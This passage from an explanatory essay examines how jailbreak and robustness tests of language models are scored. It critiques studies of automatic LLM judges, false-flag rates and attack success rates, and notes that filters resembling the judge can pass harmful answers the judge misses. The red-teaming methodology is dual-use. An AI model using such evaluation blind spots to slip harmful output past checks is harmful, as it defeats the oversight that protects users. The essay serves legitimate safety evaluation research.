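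The models were most robust to sentence-level changes and much less robust to word-level ones. Liu and colleagues see this as a weakness in handling changes at the level of meaning, but Morris's results suggest that word swaps often change what a text says. If "return the even numbers" becomes "return the level numbers", a model that writes the wrong function may be following its instructions as well as anyone could. The comparison therefore depends on whether people would still take the altered descriptions to mean the same program.

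Rewording a request can easily drop a requirement, as one of the paper's own examples shows. The paper treats "Generate SQL query for selecting records" and "Craft a database query to fetch entries" as having ostensibly the same intent, but the second doesn't mention SQL, so a query in another language would satisfy only the second.

### With chat models, the answer needs judging

Testers check a chat model's safety by sending it requests that it should refuse, often in altered form, and counting a failure if it supplies the harmful content. *Position*, by Javier Rando and colleagues, explains why such tests have no natural counterpart to a pixel budget. The right answer in an image test depends on the input, so testers limit changes to keep the original label correct. But a chat model should never give a harmful answer, whatever the prompt, so testers have no reason to keep the prompt close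 to an original.

This is close to Gilmer's content-constrained rule, except that the constraint applies to the model's answer. The tester has to decide whether the answer still provides what the user originally requested. If the altered request has become harmless, a helpful answer isn't a failure. Rando's group adds that if a user pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output may be harmful, but it reveals no meaningful new weakness.

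These tests produce too many answers for people to read, so testers usually use another language model to judge them. The judge then serves as the labelling oracle, and testers are again using one model to grade another of the same kind.

### How often are automatic judges right?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic judges with people on 6,642 answers from four openly available models. The models received harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, either directly or through one of four attack methods. People scored each answer from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and answers scoring 3 or higher counted as harmful.

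The paper reports 1,437 harmful answers (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%). The percentages must be swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The paper also says that higher scores were rarer, which fits the counts.

The researchers collected only answers that one automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. People disagreed with 78% of those flags.

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the answers, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the model that wrote the answer and the type of request. With requests sent directly, one judge scored 45% on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on answers from Gemma 27B, a larger model.

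A different cut-off wouldn't have solved the problem. For another judge, the chance that a harmful answer from the Llama model scored higher than a harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack. Combining judges didn't solve it either, because on several requests almost all of them agreed and were usually wrong.

The paper's claim that judges are only slightly better than a coin flip in adversarial safety evaluations is too broad. Its sample leaves out every response that StrongREJECT rated safe, including most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Suppose a test produces 900 refusals that a judge labels perfectly and 100 doubtful answers on which it is right 55% of the time. The judge's overall accuracy would be 95.5%.

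Even with that high accuracy, a judge could make an attack's reported success rate misleading, because the rate depends on which answers are flagged. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attacker who collects 100 independent harmless answers has a 63% chance of at least one false success. In the paper's main example, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate once the researchers allowed for false flags.

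Their correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flags that people confirm. This lowers the rate too much when several answers to the same request are flagged. If each flag had an independent 22% chance of being correct, five flags would include at least one real success 71% of the time. The correction also leaves out harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed, because people labelled only the answers it flagged.

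The researchers also propose keeping only the 41 of their 100 requests on which judges did best, which raises the judges' average accuracy to 70%. They chose these requests using the same results from which they calculated the 70%, so accuracy may be lower on new answers. The shorter list also excludes requests whose harm is hard to recognise, and a model might be especially weak on those.

### A low false-alarm rate can mislead

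*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for the evaluator it uses to compare commercial models' safeguards. The evaluator, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, scores each answer on how fully it complies, how relevant it is to the original request, and how many harmful details from a prepared list it contains. An answer counts as a successful attack only if it passes all three tests.

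Five members of the team labelled 600 answers. When the evaluator disagreed with the first label, as it did on 84 answers, people checked the answer again without seeing the earlier verdicts.

| | First labels | After the second look |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator agrees with people | 86.0% | 89.0% |
| Unsuccessful attacks wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Real successes missed | 28.5% | 23.6% |

The second look could only improve the agreement, because nobody rechecked the answers on which the evaluator and the first labeller agreed, and both might have been wrong about some of those. The evaluator also missed about a quarter of real successes, so it will tend to make models look safer than they are. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the final labels included no real successes, so the study couldn't measure how many the evaluator would miss.

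The 2.3% false-alarm rate of Timm and colleagues' evaluator can't be compared directly with StrongREJECT's 78%, because the first is a share of all unsuccessful attacks and the second is the share of flagged answers that were flagged wrongly. If 1% of attacks succeeded, Timm and colleagues' evaluator would correctly flag about 8 answers in every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 23. About a quarter of its flags would be correct, close to the 22% for StrongREJECT.

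The studies also define success differently. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts an answer as harmful if it gives some relevant information with heavy caveats. Timm's group requires specific, actionable guidance and does not count harmful instructions for a different task. Neither study checks whether the instructions would work.

### Are these problems harder than pixel norms?

Rando and colleagues argue that research on language models has moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate than pixel-norm robustness. Image tests had a clear goal, a simple limit on pixel changes, such as 8/255, and an automatic score. With chat models, researchers disagree about what counts as harmful, and people without specialist knowledge struggle to tell whether dangerous instructions are usable. Human experts still find stronger attacks than automatic searches, so a model that withstands an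 automatic search may be far from safe. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

Testing defences brings further problems. A model can be perfectly safe by refusing every request, so testers also have to measure how helpful it remains. A defence that filters answers with a system similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score while still letting through harmful answers that the judge also misses.

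Most of this seems right, but the contrast with images is less sharp. Rando and colleagues describe robustness within a norm ball as necessary but not sufficient. It is necessary only if the budget is sound, and the MNIST budget of 0.4 is not. The image problem looks well defined partly because its formula leaves out the oracle, whereas a test of harmful answers needs one to produce a score.

Timm's labels also suggest that people can agree on a narrow definition of harm. Two annotators independently labelled a fifth of the answers and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They came from the same team and had refined their instructions together on ten practice examples, so another group might label the answers differently.
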